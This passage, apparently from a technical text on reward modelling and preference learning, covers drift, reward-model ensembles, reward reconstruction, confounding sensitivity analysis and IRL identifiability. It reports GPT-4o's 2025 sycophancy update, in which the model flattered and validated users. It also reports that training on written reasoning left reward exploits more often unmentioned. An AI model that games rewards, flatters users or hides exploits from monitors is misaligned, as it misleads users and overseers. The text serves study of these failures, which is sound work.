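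A safe level of drift for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for another. Reinforcement learning took far more drift than best-of-n to raise the gold score, and also far more to lower it. Some changes to a policy increase drift without affecting quality, and a small, targeted change can do serious harm.

The usual drift figure is also an average over prompts, so it can hide a failure confined to a few prompts. Suppose that on 1 per cent of prompts, a policy goes from giving bad answers once in 1,000 times to always giving them, and is otherwise unchanged. Its drift on those prompts is ln 1,000, or 6.9, but its average drift is 0.07. That is less than the 0.19 caused by choosing the better of two samples on every prompt. A developer should therefore check the prompts with the most drift as well as the average.

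A drift penalty doesn't necessarily make a reward model safer to use. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. With the penalty, the policy reached a higher proxy score for the same drift, but no higher gold score. They caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

### Coverage ratios and effective sample size

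A developer can also estimate how much the held-out answers reveal about the trained policy. If the starting policy wrote those answers, the coverage ratio of an answer y is

w(y) = P(y | trained policy) / P(y | starting policy).

Weighting each answer by its ratio turns an average over the starting policy's answers into an estimate for the trained policy. The effective sample size,

(Σw)² / Σw²,

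is roughly the number of answers from the trained policy that would be equally informative. It equals the actual number of answers if all the weights are the same, and approaches 1 if a single answer dominates.

Suppose 10 of 10,000 held-out answers are bad, and training makes bad answers 500 times as likely, so they become half of the policy's output. Reweighting the test to match the trained policy gives each bad answer a weight of 500 and each other answer a weight of about 0.5. The effective sample size is about 40, so the 10,000 answers give roughly as much information about the trained policy as 40 answers sampled from it would.

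The effective sample size can be at its maximum even when the held-out sample misses much of what the trained policy produces. If bad answers were originally one in a million, a held-out sample of 10,000 probably contains none. If training then raised them to half of the output, every held-out answer would have a weight of 0.5, and the effective sample size would be the full 10,000. The average weight would reveal the problem, because it should be close to 1. An average of 0.5 means that about half of the trained policy's output is of a kind that the sample doesn't contain.

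For long texts, the ratio is a product of hundreds of word-by-word ratios. A few answers can dominate the sum even if training has changed only the policy's style, so a low effective sample size is often a false alarm. Comparing features such as topic and tone instead of exact texts, which is the idea behind latent positivity, reduces this problem but misses any feature nobody listed. Some learning algorithms include their own tests for a shift between training and deployment. All these checks detect unfamiliar answers, which may be better or worse than familiar ones.

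### Disagreement among reward models

A developer can train several reward models on the same comparisons and treat disagreement among them as a warning. She can also make training more cautious by giving each answer the lowest of their scores. Both methods depend on the models making different mistakes.

Suppose each of five reward models wrongly gives a top score to one answer in 1,000. If their errors are unrelated, all five will wrongly give a top score to the same answer about once in 10¹⁵ answers. But if a tenth of each model's errors are common to all five, this will happen for one answer in 10,000. Best-of-10,000 sampling then selects such an answer 63 per cent of the time, the same as best-of-1,000 with a single model. The four extra models let the developer sample ten times as many answers at the same risk.

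Reward models in a group are likely to share errors because they learn from the same labels and often start from the same base model. If annotators favour confident answers, all the models will learn to favour them too, and they will agree. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Helping or Herding?* that using a group of reward models reduces the exploitation of reward errors but does not eliminate it, because the models share some errors.

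Disagreement is therefore good evidence that at least one model is wrong, and it can help a developer choose what to relabel. But models can share an error, as the sampled rewards did when they overrated idle play in Seaquest, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

### Reconstructing the reward from behaviour

An auditor who has the starting and trained policies, but not the reward model, can work backwards from their behaviour. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, assume that training produced the ideal policy for some reward and a drift penalty of weight τ. Rearranging the reweighting formula then gives

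score(y) = τ × ln( P(y | trained policy) / P(y | starting policy) ) + a constant for each prompt.

An answer that became four times as likely must therefore score 1.39τ higher than an answer to the same prompt whose probability didn't change. The method has three steps:

1. For each prompt, mix one answer from the trained policy with several from the starting policy, and train a neural network to pick out the first. The network's scores are the reconstructed reward.
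2. Use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into simpler features, to write each score as a sum of contributions from features.
3. Collect some answers known to have exploited the original reward. Flag the features that add to the score and contribute at least two standard deviations more on these answers than they usually do.

In the experiments, the reconstructed rewards had a correlation of at least 0.89 with the known rewards. Policies trained on the reconstructed rewards won about half of their comparisons with the original trained policies, as expected if the two were equally good. The flagged features also separated exploitative answers from others fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.91 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Flagging answers by their proxy score gave an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.79.

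The third step works only for problems that someone has already noticed. Beigi and colleagues tested it on three well-documented ones, including overlong answers and excessive refusals. They accept that many reward functions can explain the same policy, and look only for one that accounts for the change in behaviour. Someone still has to decide whether that change was an improvement. If training made a chatbot more agreeable, the reconstruction can reveal a reward for agreeableness, but not whether users are better off.

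Developers can also look for signs of exploitation in the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but training can make this evidence less reliable. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small run that trained on this reasoning directly. During training, terms related to exploiting the reward became 61 per cent rarer, while the share of exploits that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

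### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April and explained the decisions behind the release in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

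OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but according to OpenAI's early assessment, together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings probably made the problem worse because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

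The update passed most of its checks. Offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared test questions, generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. But OpenAI's A/B tests measure success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new reward signal used. A model that had learned to win approval through flattery would probably do well on such a test. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy.

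Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, although they did not specifically identify sycophancy and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based on these impressions alone. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later described this as "the wrong call".

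A reward model that predicted every thumbs-up correctly would still have rewarded flattery whenever users enjoyed it, so better coverage would not have been enough to prevent the problem. OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback in its first statement, which Willison quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. Similarly, people in the experiment by Liang and colleagues rated the shopping chatbot highly until they learned whether their purchases met their needs.

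After the rollback, OpenAI started adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also committed to blocking future releases because of qualitative warnings, even when A/B tests look good.

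## How wrong must an assumption be before the conclusion changes?

Developers often can't test whether something unrecorded influenced people's ratings, but they can calculate how strong that influence would have to be to overturn a conclusion. Statisticians call this sensitivity analysis. The analyst chooses a measure of how badly an assumption fails, recomputes the conclusion over a range of values, and reports the flip value, where the conclusion changes.

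An early example comes from the debate about smoking. In 1958 the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a genetic predisposition might explain why smokers get more lung cancer. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues replied in 1959 that if smoking did no harm, the predisposition would have to be nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, a calculation that needed no data about the supposed gene. A difference that large seemed unlikely, so the calculation strengthened the case against smoking. Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya (2017) recount this example in *Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap*.

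### Bounding the value of a policy

Many recent methods use the marginal sensitivity model, which the statistician Zhiqiang Tan proposed in 2006. It helps an analyst judge a new policy from records of past decisions, such as doctors' prescriptions. Let e(x) be the probability that a patient with recorded traits x gets a drug, and e(x, u) the probability once we also know an unrecorded trait u. The model assumes that

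1/Λ ≤ [e(x, u) / (1 − e(x, u))] / [e(x) / (1 − e(x))] ≤ Λ.

With Λ = 1, the unrecorded trait has no effect on who gets the drug, so unconfoundedness holds. With Λ = 2, the trait can at most double or halve the odds of getting the drug. The analyst doesn't have to assume anything about how the trait affects the odds within those limits, as *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing* (2021) points out.

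Suppose 100 patients have identical records. Doctors gave a drug to 50 of them, and 30 of those 50 recovered. If the doctors chose at random, each treated patient represents two people, so about 60 would recover if all 100 got the drug. But the doctors may have favoured patients who looked strong. With Λ = 2, a patient's chance of getting the drug was between 1/3 and 2/3, so each treated patient represents between 1.5 and 3 people. In the worst case, the 30 who recovered represent 45 people and the other 20 represent the remaining 55, so 45 would recover. In the best case, the 20 who didn't recover represent 30 people, so 70 would recover.

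If 50 in 100 patients recover with the existing treatment, the flip value of Λ is 1.5. At that value, the 30 recovered patients might represent only 50 people, so the new drug might be no better than the existing treatment.

The same Λ creates more uncertainty when the records contain few examples of the action in question. If doctors had given the drug to only 10 per cent of patients, each treated patient would represent between 5.5 and 19 people at Λ = 2. *Local Sensitivity Under Transport Restrictions* (2026) reaches the same conclusion in a more general setting.

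### Policies that allow for hidden influences

Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, use these bounds to choose a policy. For a given Λ, they pick the policy with the largest worst-case improvement over a baseline, such as treating nobody.

Kallus and Zhou tested the method on hormone replacement therapy. An observational study had suggested that the therapy reduced coronary heart disease by 40 to 50 per cent, but researchers had to stop the therapy arm of a parallel randomised trial early because heart disease had increased. One possible reason for the discrepancy is that women who chose the therapy also had healthier habits. Kallus and Zhou learned policies from the observational study and scored them on the trial. They used blood pressure as the outcome and added an artificial bonus for treatment, which they varied.

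With a moderate bonus, standard methods did more harm than treating nobody, while the cautious method did better than treating nobody for some values of Λ. When treatment was good for almost everyone, the cautious method did worse than a standard one because it treated too few people.

According to *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026), some of the caution in Kallus and Zhou's policies is unnecessary, because the bound they used is loose. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Hess, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) also derives a sharper bound.

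Jin and colleagues applied their robust method to two American programmes. For a job-training scheme, a standard method recommended training nearly everyone. As they raised Λ, the recommendation narrowed to people with more education but lower previous earnings. For the preschool programme Head Start, the standard method recommended enrolling no children, while the robust method gave priority to those with lower family incomes and less educated mothers. In both cases, the recommended policy depended on an assumption that could not be checked against the data.

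### Hidden influences at every step

Small influences on each decision can add up when an agent makes many decisions in a row. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) gives an example, restated here with patients. Half the patients are strong and will recover whatever the doctors do, and the other half are weak and won't. At each visit, doctors give a useless drug to 59 per cent of strong patients and 41 per cent of weak ones. After ten visits, strong patients outnumber weak ones by 32 to 1 among those who got the drug every time. Judging by the records, 97 per cent of patients would recover if they always got the drug and 3 per cent if they never did, but the true figure is 50 per cent either way.

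This example has Γ = 2, where Γ is the largest possible ratio between the odds for two patients with the same records. Λ instead compares one patient's odds with the average for patients with the same records. Zhao and colleagues showed that a Γ of 4 is about as permissive as a Λ between 2 and 4. In general, the imbalance in the example grows as Γ to the power of half the number of visits.

Namkoong and colleagues therefore concentrate on cases where a hidden influence affects only one known decision. For instance, doctors may use information they don't record to decide whether to give antibiotics when a patient arrives, then follow a standard protocol. The table shows the flip values for two simulated comparisons in which the better policy also looked better. The naive bound multiplies or divides every outcome by Γ. The tighter bound also requires the weights to be consistent with one another,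 as when the treated patients had to represent exactly 100 people.

| Simulated comparison | Actual Γ | Flip value, tighter bound | Flip value, naive bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis: antibiotics on arrival or not | 5 | 5.6 | 1.75 |
| Autism: adaptive or fixed therapy | 1 | 2.78 | 1.32 |

A low flip value can therefore result from a crude calculation as well as a fragile conclusion. In another version of the autism simulation, the adaptive therapy was worse, but a standard estimate ranked it first. With Γ set to 2, the tighter bound showed that a hidden influence could explain the therapy's entire apparent advantage.

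In *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, Kallus and Zhou (2020) bound the long-run value of a policy when a hidden influence can affect every decision. They have to assume that past actions don't affect this influence, which could be a fixed trait, such as a patient's attitude to risk, or something that varies independently at each step. They warn that without this assumption the bounds may have to be "exponentially conservative".

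In one simulation by Kallus and Zhou, the agent took an action with odds of 1 to 3 in one hidden condition and 3 to 1 in the other, so the recorded odds were even. When the analyst allowed the true odds to differ from the recorded odds by up to a factor of 3, which was the actual difference, the bounds contained the policy's true value in every version of the simulation. Kallus and Zhou recommend using such bounds to guide further data collection or a randomised trial, not to replace them.

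### The canteen again

The following calculation is an illustration of how the same idea could apply to preference data. In the canteen, diners ordered dish A with log-odds of 1.0, which the analyst took for a preference. Suppose an unrecorded influence can multiply the odds of a choice by at most Λ. The true gap then lies between

1.0 − ln Λ and 1.0 + ln Λ.

The sign of the gap is certain as long as Λ, the largest factor by which a habit could multiply the odds, is below exp(1), or about 2.72. An analyst who allows only for Λ = 2 gets a range of 0.31 to 1.69, so she would report that A is better even if some habit doubles the odds. But the true gap is −0.5. The actual habit multiplied the odds by exp(1.5), or about 4.5, so her range would include the true gap only if she allowed for a Λ at least that large.

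Collecting more orders helps only up to a point. After 100 orders, the lower end of the statistical interval is 0.56, so the flip value is exp(0.56), or 1.75. After 10,000 orders, the flip value is 2.60, and it can't rise above exp(1.0), or 2.72, as long as the observed log-odds stay at 1.0.

Ignoring sampling error, the flip value for any pair of options equals the observed odds. A win rate of 60 per cent gives a flip value of 1.5, and 88 per cent gives about 7. A developer who thinks unrecorded influences could double the odds should therefore treat any pair with a win rate below 67 per cent as undecided.

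### Refitting an IRL model

IRL has no single number like Λ that covers every mistake in the behavioural model. An analyst can instead refit the reward under several discount rates, behavioural models and sets of options; three of each would give 27 learned rewards. She can then measure how far apart these rewards are with a distance such as STARC, check whether the best policy changes, and calculate how much reward each policy would lose under the other rewards.

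For example, an analyst knows that the direct walk is worth 5 to Mia, the commuter who likes to stop at a café, and that the second leg of the café route is worth 4. From her behaviour, he estimates the value of the first leg as r = 5.6 − 4γ. A navigation app uses this estimate to choose between her usual way to the café and another worth 1.8. The estimate is 2.20 at γ = 0.85, 2.00 at γ = 0.90 and 1.64 at γ = 0.99. The app should choose the usual way unless γ is above 0.95, the flip value.

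In their Lunar Lander test, Hong and colleagues similarly kept the human data fixed and refitted the reward under a series of behavioural models. They knew the true position of the landing pad, so they could measure the error in each fit. Analysts normally don't know the true reward, so they can see only how much the estimate changes between models.

In the grid experiments, the same misjudgement of the risk of slipping caused a larger reward error in one grid than in the other two, but it also changed the demonstrator's behaviour more. The change in behaviour was a better guide to the reward error than the size of the misjudgement. This suggests that an analyst should choose models whose predictions differ meaningfully, rather than models with evenly spaced parameter values.

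Testing the policy in the environment where it will operate is also important, because some environments can greatly amplify small errors in the reward. For this reason, Hong and colleagues measured errors in the reward rather than losses from the resulting policy. A reward might lead to the same route under every discount rate today, but to different routes after a road closes.

### Justifying the range

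A flip value of 2 is reassuring only if a violation that large is implausible. Analysts commonly judge this by leaving out each recorded trait in turn and seeing how much the estimated odds of treatment change. In the hormone therapy data, Kallus and Zhou found that for most traits the odds changed by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2, although age and a few others mattered more. An analyst who believes that no missing trait is as informative as age could take 1.2 as the upper limit. This reasoning fails if the researchers happened to record the less important traits.

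Kallus and Zhou also plot how each policy would perform if the hidden influence were stronger than its designer assumed. A policy designed for a factor of only 1.05 could do considerable harm at factors between 1.1 and 1.2. A policy designed for 1.14 remained safe up to 1.2, and performed only slightly worse if the real influence was weaker.

Experiments can provide a firmer basis for choosing the limit. In the job-training study, eligibility for the programme was random, which gave Jin and colleagues separate bounds on its effect. They chose the smallest Λ whose lower bound was no higher than the experiment's. Similarly, shuffling the canteen's menu would show that position alone multiplies the odds by 4.5, so a limit of 2 for other habits might be too low.

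*PUID* (2026), a method for recommender systems, estimates the strength of hidden influences from the recorded data alone. It assumes that these influences matter less when recorded features explain more of what users were shown. The data can't confirm this assumption, so the method replaces one untestable assumption with another.

Skalse and Abate note that reinforcement learning researchers usually choose a discount rate somewhat arbitrarily, and that it can be hard to work out afterwards which rate produced a given policy. Little evidence therefore supports a narrow range around the customary value.

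Researchers also disagree about whether the number used to measure a violation needs a concrete interpretation. Some hold that it's enough to know that the original assumption may be false, without specifying why. Jun and Zincenko (2026), in *Sensitivity Analysis for the Average Treatment Effect under Discrete Unobserved Confounders*, reply that a researcher needs to understand what a violation represents to judge how plausible it is. They use the number of hidden types of people instead of an odds ratio. In a well-known set of job-training data, a standard estimate of the effect was 0.07. Allowing for two hidden types gave 0.28 or 0.56, and with three or more the range was as wide as with no limit on the number of types. I find their reply convincing for preference data, where a developer can investigate whether some habit doubles the odds.

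Another objection is that the worst case is too pessimistic, because hidden influences rarely combine in the most harmful way. *Stochastic Sensitivity Analysis for Matched Observational Studies* (2026) addresses this by gradually ruling out the most extreme combinations. This is reasonable when the influences push in different directions, but a habit shared by all diners pushes every order in the same direction, which makes the worst case realistic.

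### When all the models agree

Tess behaves identically to Mia, but her true value for the first leg is 92. The analyst who studied Mia would get the same estimates for Tess. The analyst makes the same wrong assumption about Tess's second leg in every refit, so trying more discount rates would not reveal the error.

Zhao and colleagues make a related criticism of analyses that try a few specific forms of hidden influence and hope the results extend to similar ones. No such list can cover every possibility. An IRL analyst who refits 27 models has checked only those 27, whereas the marginal sensitivity model covers every hidden influence up to a chosen strength, Λ.

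As with groups of reward models, disagreement is more informative than agreement. In the lava example, the robot's list of options made it almost certain that the woman liked lava, while the correct list made the opposite more likely. A robot that had tried both lists would have known that its conclusion depended on which one it used. It helps to include models that make different kinds of mistakes, such as one that treats delay as indifference and another that treats it as procrastination.

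### Which labels to collect next

If the plausible range includes values that would change the conclusion, the analyst needs new information. Suppose 10 per cent of a chatbot's users rate an answer, and half of them approve. If the odds of approval among the silent users differ from the raters' odds by a factor of at most 2, between 33 and 67 per cent of the silent users would approve, so overall approval is between 35 and 65 per cent. More ratings from the same kinds of users would make the estimates of these limits more precise but would not narrow the range between them.

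In *Hidden Tails*, Mansouri (2026) studies this problem for models that predict yes-or-no outcomes and works out which missing labels to obtain first. The most useful labels are those that are most uncertain and most affect the measured error, relative to the cost of getting them. In a test on loan repayments with some known outcomes hidden, obtaining about 16 per cent of the missing labels in this order removed a median of 61 per cent of the uncertainty they caused, while choosing the same share at random removed 16 per cent.

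## Which violations can no test on the same data reveal?

Even an analyst with every missing label could learn the exact opposite of the true reward. When the canteen's diners ordered dish A out of habit whenever it was on the menu, no record of their orders could show whether they also enjoyed it. Theorists have proved that the same problem affects demonstrations and comparisons in general.

### Any behaviour fits any reward

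Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function and a planner. The planner is a behavioural model that can be any rule for turning rewards into behaviour, however irrational. They assume the analyst already knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching the person for longer would add no information.

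Suppose Nora takes the bus when it rains and cycles when it is dry. In each kind of weather she prefers one of the two, which gives four possible rewards. There are also four possible behaviours. A planner assigns a behaviour to each reward, so there are 4⁴ = 256 planners and 4 × 256 = 1,024 planner-reward pairs.

Nora's behaviour rules out 768 of these pairs but leaves 4³ = 64 for each reward, because the planner must map that reward to her actual behaviour but can map each of the other three to any behaviour. An analyst who started with equal probabilities for all pairs therefore still gives each reward a probability of one quarter.

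The general theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward. The proof is to choose the planner that produces the behaviour whatever the reward is. The best a robot choosing for Nora can guarantee is therefore to lose no more than half of what is at stake, which it could also achieve by tossing a coin.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Scientists often deal with an excess of explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward. Here are four explanations of Nora's behaviour:

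| What Nora values | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Follows the rule "bus in rain, bicycle otherwise" |
| Obeying the rule | Picks the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Disobeying the rule | Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| Exercise and dry clothes | Weighs them up, but overestimates how wet light rain would make her |

Each of the first three explanations can be written as a program that contains only the rule and a few extra lines. No explanation can be much shorter than the rule, because running the explanation produces the rule. The first three are therefore close to the shortest possible.

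The fourth is the sensible one, but we can reverse it without changing Nora's behaviour. If we reverse her reward, so that she hates exercise and dry clothes, and give her a planner that treats every reward as its opposite, the two reversals cancel. The reversed program is only slightly longer, so a preference for simplicity can't reliably distinguish her reward from its exact negative.

A slight difference in length could still matter. A common way to favour simple programs halves the probability for each extra bit, so ten bits would change the odds by a factor of about 1,000. But the difference in length depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that somebody could design a language in which the sensible explanation is just "0". Their result applies to languages in which steps such as reversing a sign take little code.

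They also conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer than the first three, because it must specify the exact strength of every bias and because nobody has found a simple method for inferring people's goals from their behaviour. I don't find this convincing. If complicated goals and biases produce the behaviour, describing them could be the shortest way to describe it. The evil twin is a problem whether or not the conjecture is true.

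### Any comparisons fit any scores

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* contains a similar result for comparisons, whose log-odds it models as ℓ = η + β × Δ (a default plus attention times the difference in reward). Take any scores v at all and any attention that is not negative, and set

η = ℓ − β × (vᵢ − vⱼ).

Substituting this into the model gives the observed ℓ for every pair, so any candidate reward can reproduce the data exactly with some choice of defaults.

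The canteen could add a dish C that diners choose less often than B. With β = 1, these two explanations rank the dishes in opposite orders:

| Dish | Enjoyment (first explanation) | Habit (first explanation) | Enjoyment (second explanation) | Habit (second explanation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −1.0 | 0 | 0.5 | −1.5 |

For each dish, enjoyment and habit add up to the same total under both explanations, so both predict that A beats B 73 per cent of the time, B beats C 73 per cent of the time and A beats C 88 per cent of the time. The data pass the cycle test and any other test of fit, even if the second explanation is true and the canteen has the ranking backwards.

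If we assume that there are no defaults, the scores must agree with the majority on every pair. The data still don't determine the size of each gap between scores, because attention may differ from pair to pair.

Some assumption about people therefore has to come from outside the data, and every standard method already contains one. Boltzmann rationality with a positive β excludes Nora's evil twin, and the Bradley–Terry model excludes habits. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) makes the assumption explicit by declaring how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible behaviour. If we declare that Nora loses at most a quarter of what is at stake, the reversed reward is impossible, because under it she would lose everything at stake. A reward of zero for everything remains possible, because nobody can lose anything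 under it. Her behaviour can't confirm the declared figure.

### Response times and gaze

New kinds of data can help reveal some of these violations. One of the easiest to collect is the time people take to choose. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) cites cognitive experiments in which people with stronger preferences decided faster.

The drift-diffusion model is the usual account of how a person chooses between two options and how long she takes. Evidence builds up with random fluctuations, at an average rate equal to the difference in reward. She chooses one option when the total reaches a threshold b, and the other when it reaches −b. If we ignore her response times, her choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with a noise level set by b.

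*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* examines an existing experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters knew the right answers. A choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer and by how much, but only 0.0001 bits about the size of that gap alone. The response time carried 0.035 bits about the size. On average, people took 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest.

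In the gaze recordings, looking at one bar for an extra second was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log-odds of choosing it, nearly as much as making the bar one step better. A default could explain this, but people may also look longer at an option because they are already leaning towards it.

The experiment measured perception rather than preference, and nothing relevant was hidden from the participants. An annotator who overlooks a bug in fluent code might take as long as one who compares two equally good answers. The bug can't speed up her decision if she never notices it, so response times would not distinguish the two cases.

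Response times are more promising when people want different things. In the Pell Grant example, a majority that loses a little from a mention of the grant outvotes a minority that gains a lot. Under the drift-diffusion model with b = 1, about 70 per cent of votes go against mentioning it. But the users who gain take 0.10 units of time to respond on average, while those who lose take 0.76.

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that weighting votes by speed can recover the average gain, even if each person votes only once and anonymously. For fast votes, the weight is close to b/t − 1/b, where t is the response time and b is a parameter they show how to estimate from the same data. With b = 1, a vote after 0.1 units counts about 9 times as much as one after 0.5. On simulated data and real choices between earlier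 and later payments, estimating b worked as well as knowing it in advance, while a method that used only the choices converged to a biased answer.

The proof requires everyone to have the same threshold. If the users who gain from the grant are just hasty, the method will overestimate how strongly they feel. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) also uses response times to overcome a limit of votes alone, and it assumes a fixed threshold. Habit is another problem, because a diner who orders dish A automatically may choose as quickly as one who loves it.

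### The same reward in different circumstances

Potential shaping makes demonstrations ambiguous in a second way, even if the analyst knows exactly how people plan. It leaves one number undetermined for each situation. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) study people who choose by a Boltzmann-like rule with a known noise level. They prove that observing two such people who have the same reward but different discount factors, or who act in sufficiently different environments, can determine the reward up to a constant.

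The three commuters, who behave identically at a discount factor of 0.90, show why. If they planned with a factor of 0.91, Mia would still take the café route 65 per cent of the time, but Tess would take it 41 per cent of the time and Una almost never. Suppose the analyst knows that the direct walk is worth 5 to Mia and writes x and y for the two legs of the café route. Her behaviour at the two rates gives

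x + 0.90y = 5.60 and x + 0.91y = 5.64.

Subtracting gives 0.01y = 0.04, so y = 4 and x = 2.

Dividing by 0.01 also multiplies any measurement error by 100. Even with 11,000 recorded journeys at each rate, the standard error of y would be about 2.8, compared with about 0.07 if the rates were 0.90 and 0.50. Cao and colleagues state the general requirement that the equations be well conditioned, so that small errors in the data cause only small errors in the answer.

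An analyst can check in advance whether two environments are different enough. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, stack one block of rows for each action a,

[ I − γ₁T₁(a), I − γ₂T₂(a) ],

where I is the identity matrix and T₁(a) and T₂(a) contain the probabilities of moving between situations in the two environments. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the stacked matrix has rank 2n − 1. The rank is very sensitive to small errors in the estimated probabilities, so Rolland and colleagues also provide a version for approximate ones.

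They prove that no number of environments is enough if some part of the situation, such as the weather, changes independently of everything else, including what people do. A commuter who enjoys sunshine behaves just like one who doesn't, because neither can change the weather. This ambiguity is harmless as long as the machine can't change the weather either.

The choice of environments matters more than the number. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that a learner free to design the environments needs only log(d/ε) of them, up to a constant factor, where d is the number of situations and ε is the error. In an example from *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026), two grids have the same features but different layouts. Feedback in the first grid is enough to learn a reward that works in both, but even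 unlimited feedback in the second leaves an ambiguity that can cause failures in the first.

None of this rules out the evil twin, a commuter who favours whatever is worse for her (β = −1) and for whom the direct walk is worth −5 and the café legs −2 and −4. Her behaviour matches Mia's at every discount rate, so the analyst would again conclude that x = 2 and y = 4. Observing more environments resolves the ambiguity about rewards only if the analyst already knows how the person plans.

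### Randomising the order or the default

Changing something that should not affect people's preferences can reveal how much it affects their choices. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, imagine a company that asks customers for permission to use their data. In their example, 40 per cent of customers give permission when they have to opt in, and 65 per cent give it when they have to opt out to refuse.

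Suppose the company assigns the default at random, and the default never makes anyone choose its opposite. The 40 per cent who opt in would give permission under either default, and the 35 per cent who opt out would refuse under either. The other 25 per cent follow the default. Among customers who choose consistently, 40/75, or 53 per cent, prefer to share their data. Among all customers, the figure could be anywhere from 40 to 65 per cent, because the choices of those who follow the default don't reveal what they prefer.

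Goldin and Reck have to assume that consistent choices reflect real preferences. They acknowledge that this assumption fails when people make the same mistake under every default. Shuffling the canteen's menu exposes a habit of choosing the top item, but not a habit of choosing dish A.

In the HelpSteer2-Preference dataset, annotators compared pairs of chatbot answers, preferring the second answer in 41.6 per cent of tasks and the first in 36.5 per cent. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) suggests that annotators may favour what they read last, or that stronger models may have written more of the second answers. Showing each pair in both orders, to different annotators chosen at random, would have distinguished between these explanations.

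Removing an order effect doesn't guarantee better judgements. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) studied language models that grade text by choosing from a list of scores. Balancing the order of the list improved agreement with human ratings in 8 of 12 tests, mainly for the models with the strongest position bias. The other four results were inconclusive.

### Asking people what they want

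The canteen could ask diners which dish they enjoy more. This would help if habit affects their orders but not their answers. Formally, though, an answer is also behaviour, and for any reward, some planner would produce that answer, so the analyst has to assume that people know what they want and report it honestly.

Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that such reports are unstable. The order of survey questions can change how people describe their own values. In a study of a well-known puzzle about risky choices, some participants changed their minds about which answer was rational after hearing an argument for one of the answers.

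HelpSteer2-Preference allows a partial check, because annotators also rated each answer separately for helpfulness. The difference between the two ratings correlated at 0.90 with the strength of the preference. But the ratings favoured the second answer too, by 39.3 to 33.9 per cent. Either the second answers really were better, or the order influenced both kinds of judgement. Two measures can agree because they share a bias, so the high correlation doesn't rule out an effect of order.

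Annotators also explained their preferences in writing, but using these explanations didn't make the reward model more accurate. Wang and colleagues trained a model to write a justification before its verdict, and it scored 88.1 on a benchmark, compared with 90.0 for a version trained to give only the verdict.

### Does common sense exclude the perverse explanations?

Ordinary knowledge of people rules out a planner that always pursues the opposite of what it values, so nobody believes that Nora hates dry clothes and is consistently bad at getting wet. A developer can reasonably build this knowledge into a method. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that people routinely judge one another's goals and often reach the same verdict. They conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observing behaviour alone.

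Two ordinary explanations can also imply opposite rewards. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand. She can lose only if he holds one particular pair of cards, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want his money and have calculated that he probably doesn't hold that pair, or she may want to seduce him by letting him win and have concluded from his confidence that he does. The two rewards are exact negatives of each other in this situation.

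Knowing how Alice reached her decision would help, because if she looked only at the cards, she was probably after the money. But working out how she decided from a brain or a program requires knowing what its internal signals represent. Watching her when she knows Bob's cards would also help, if we assume she then acts sensibly to get what she wants.

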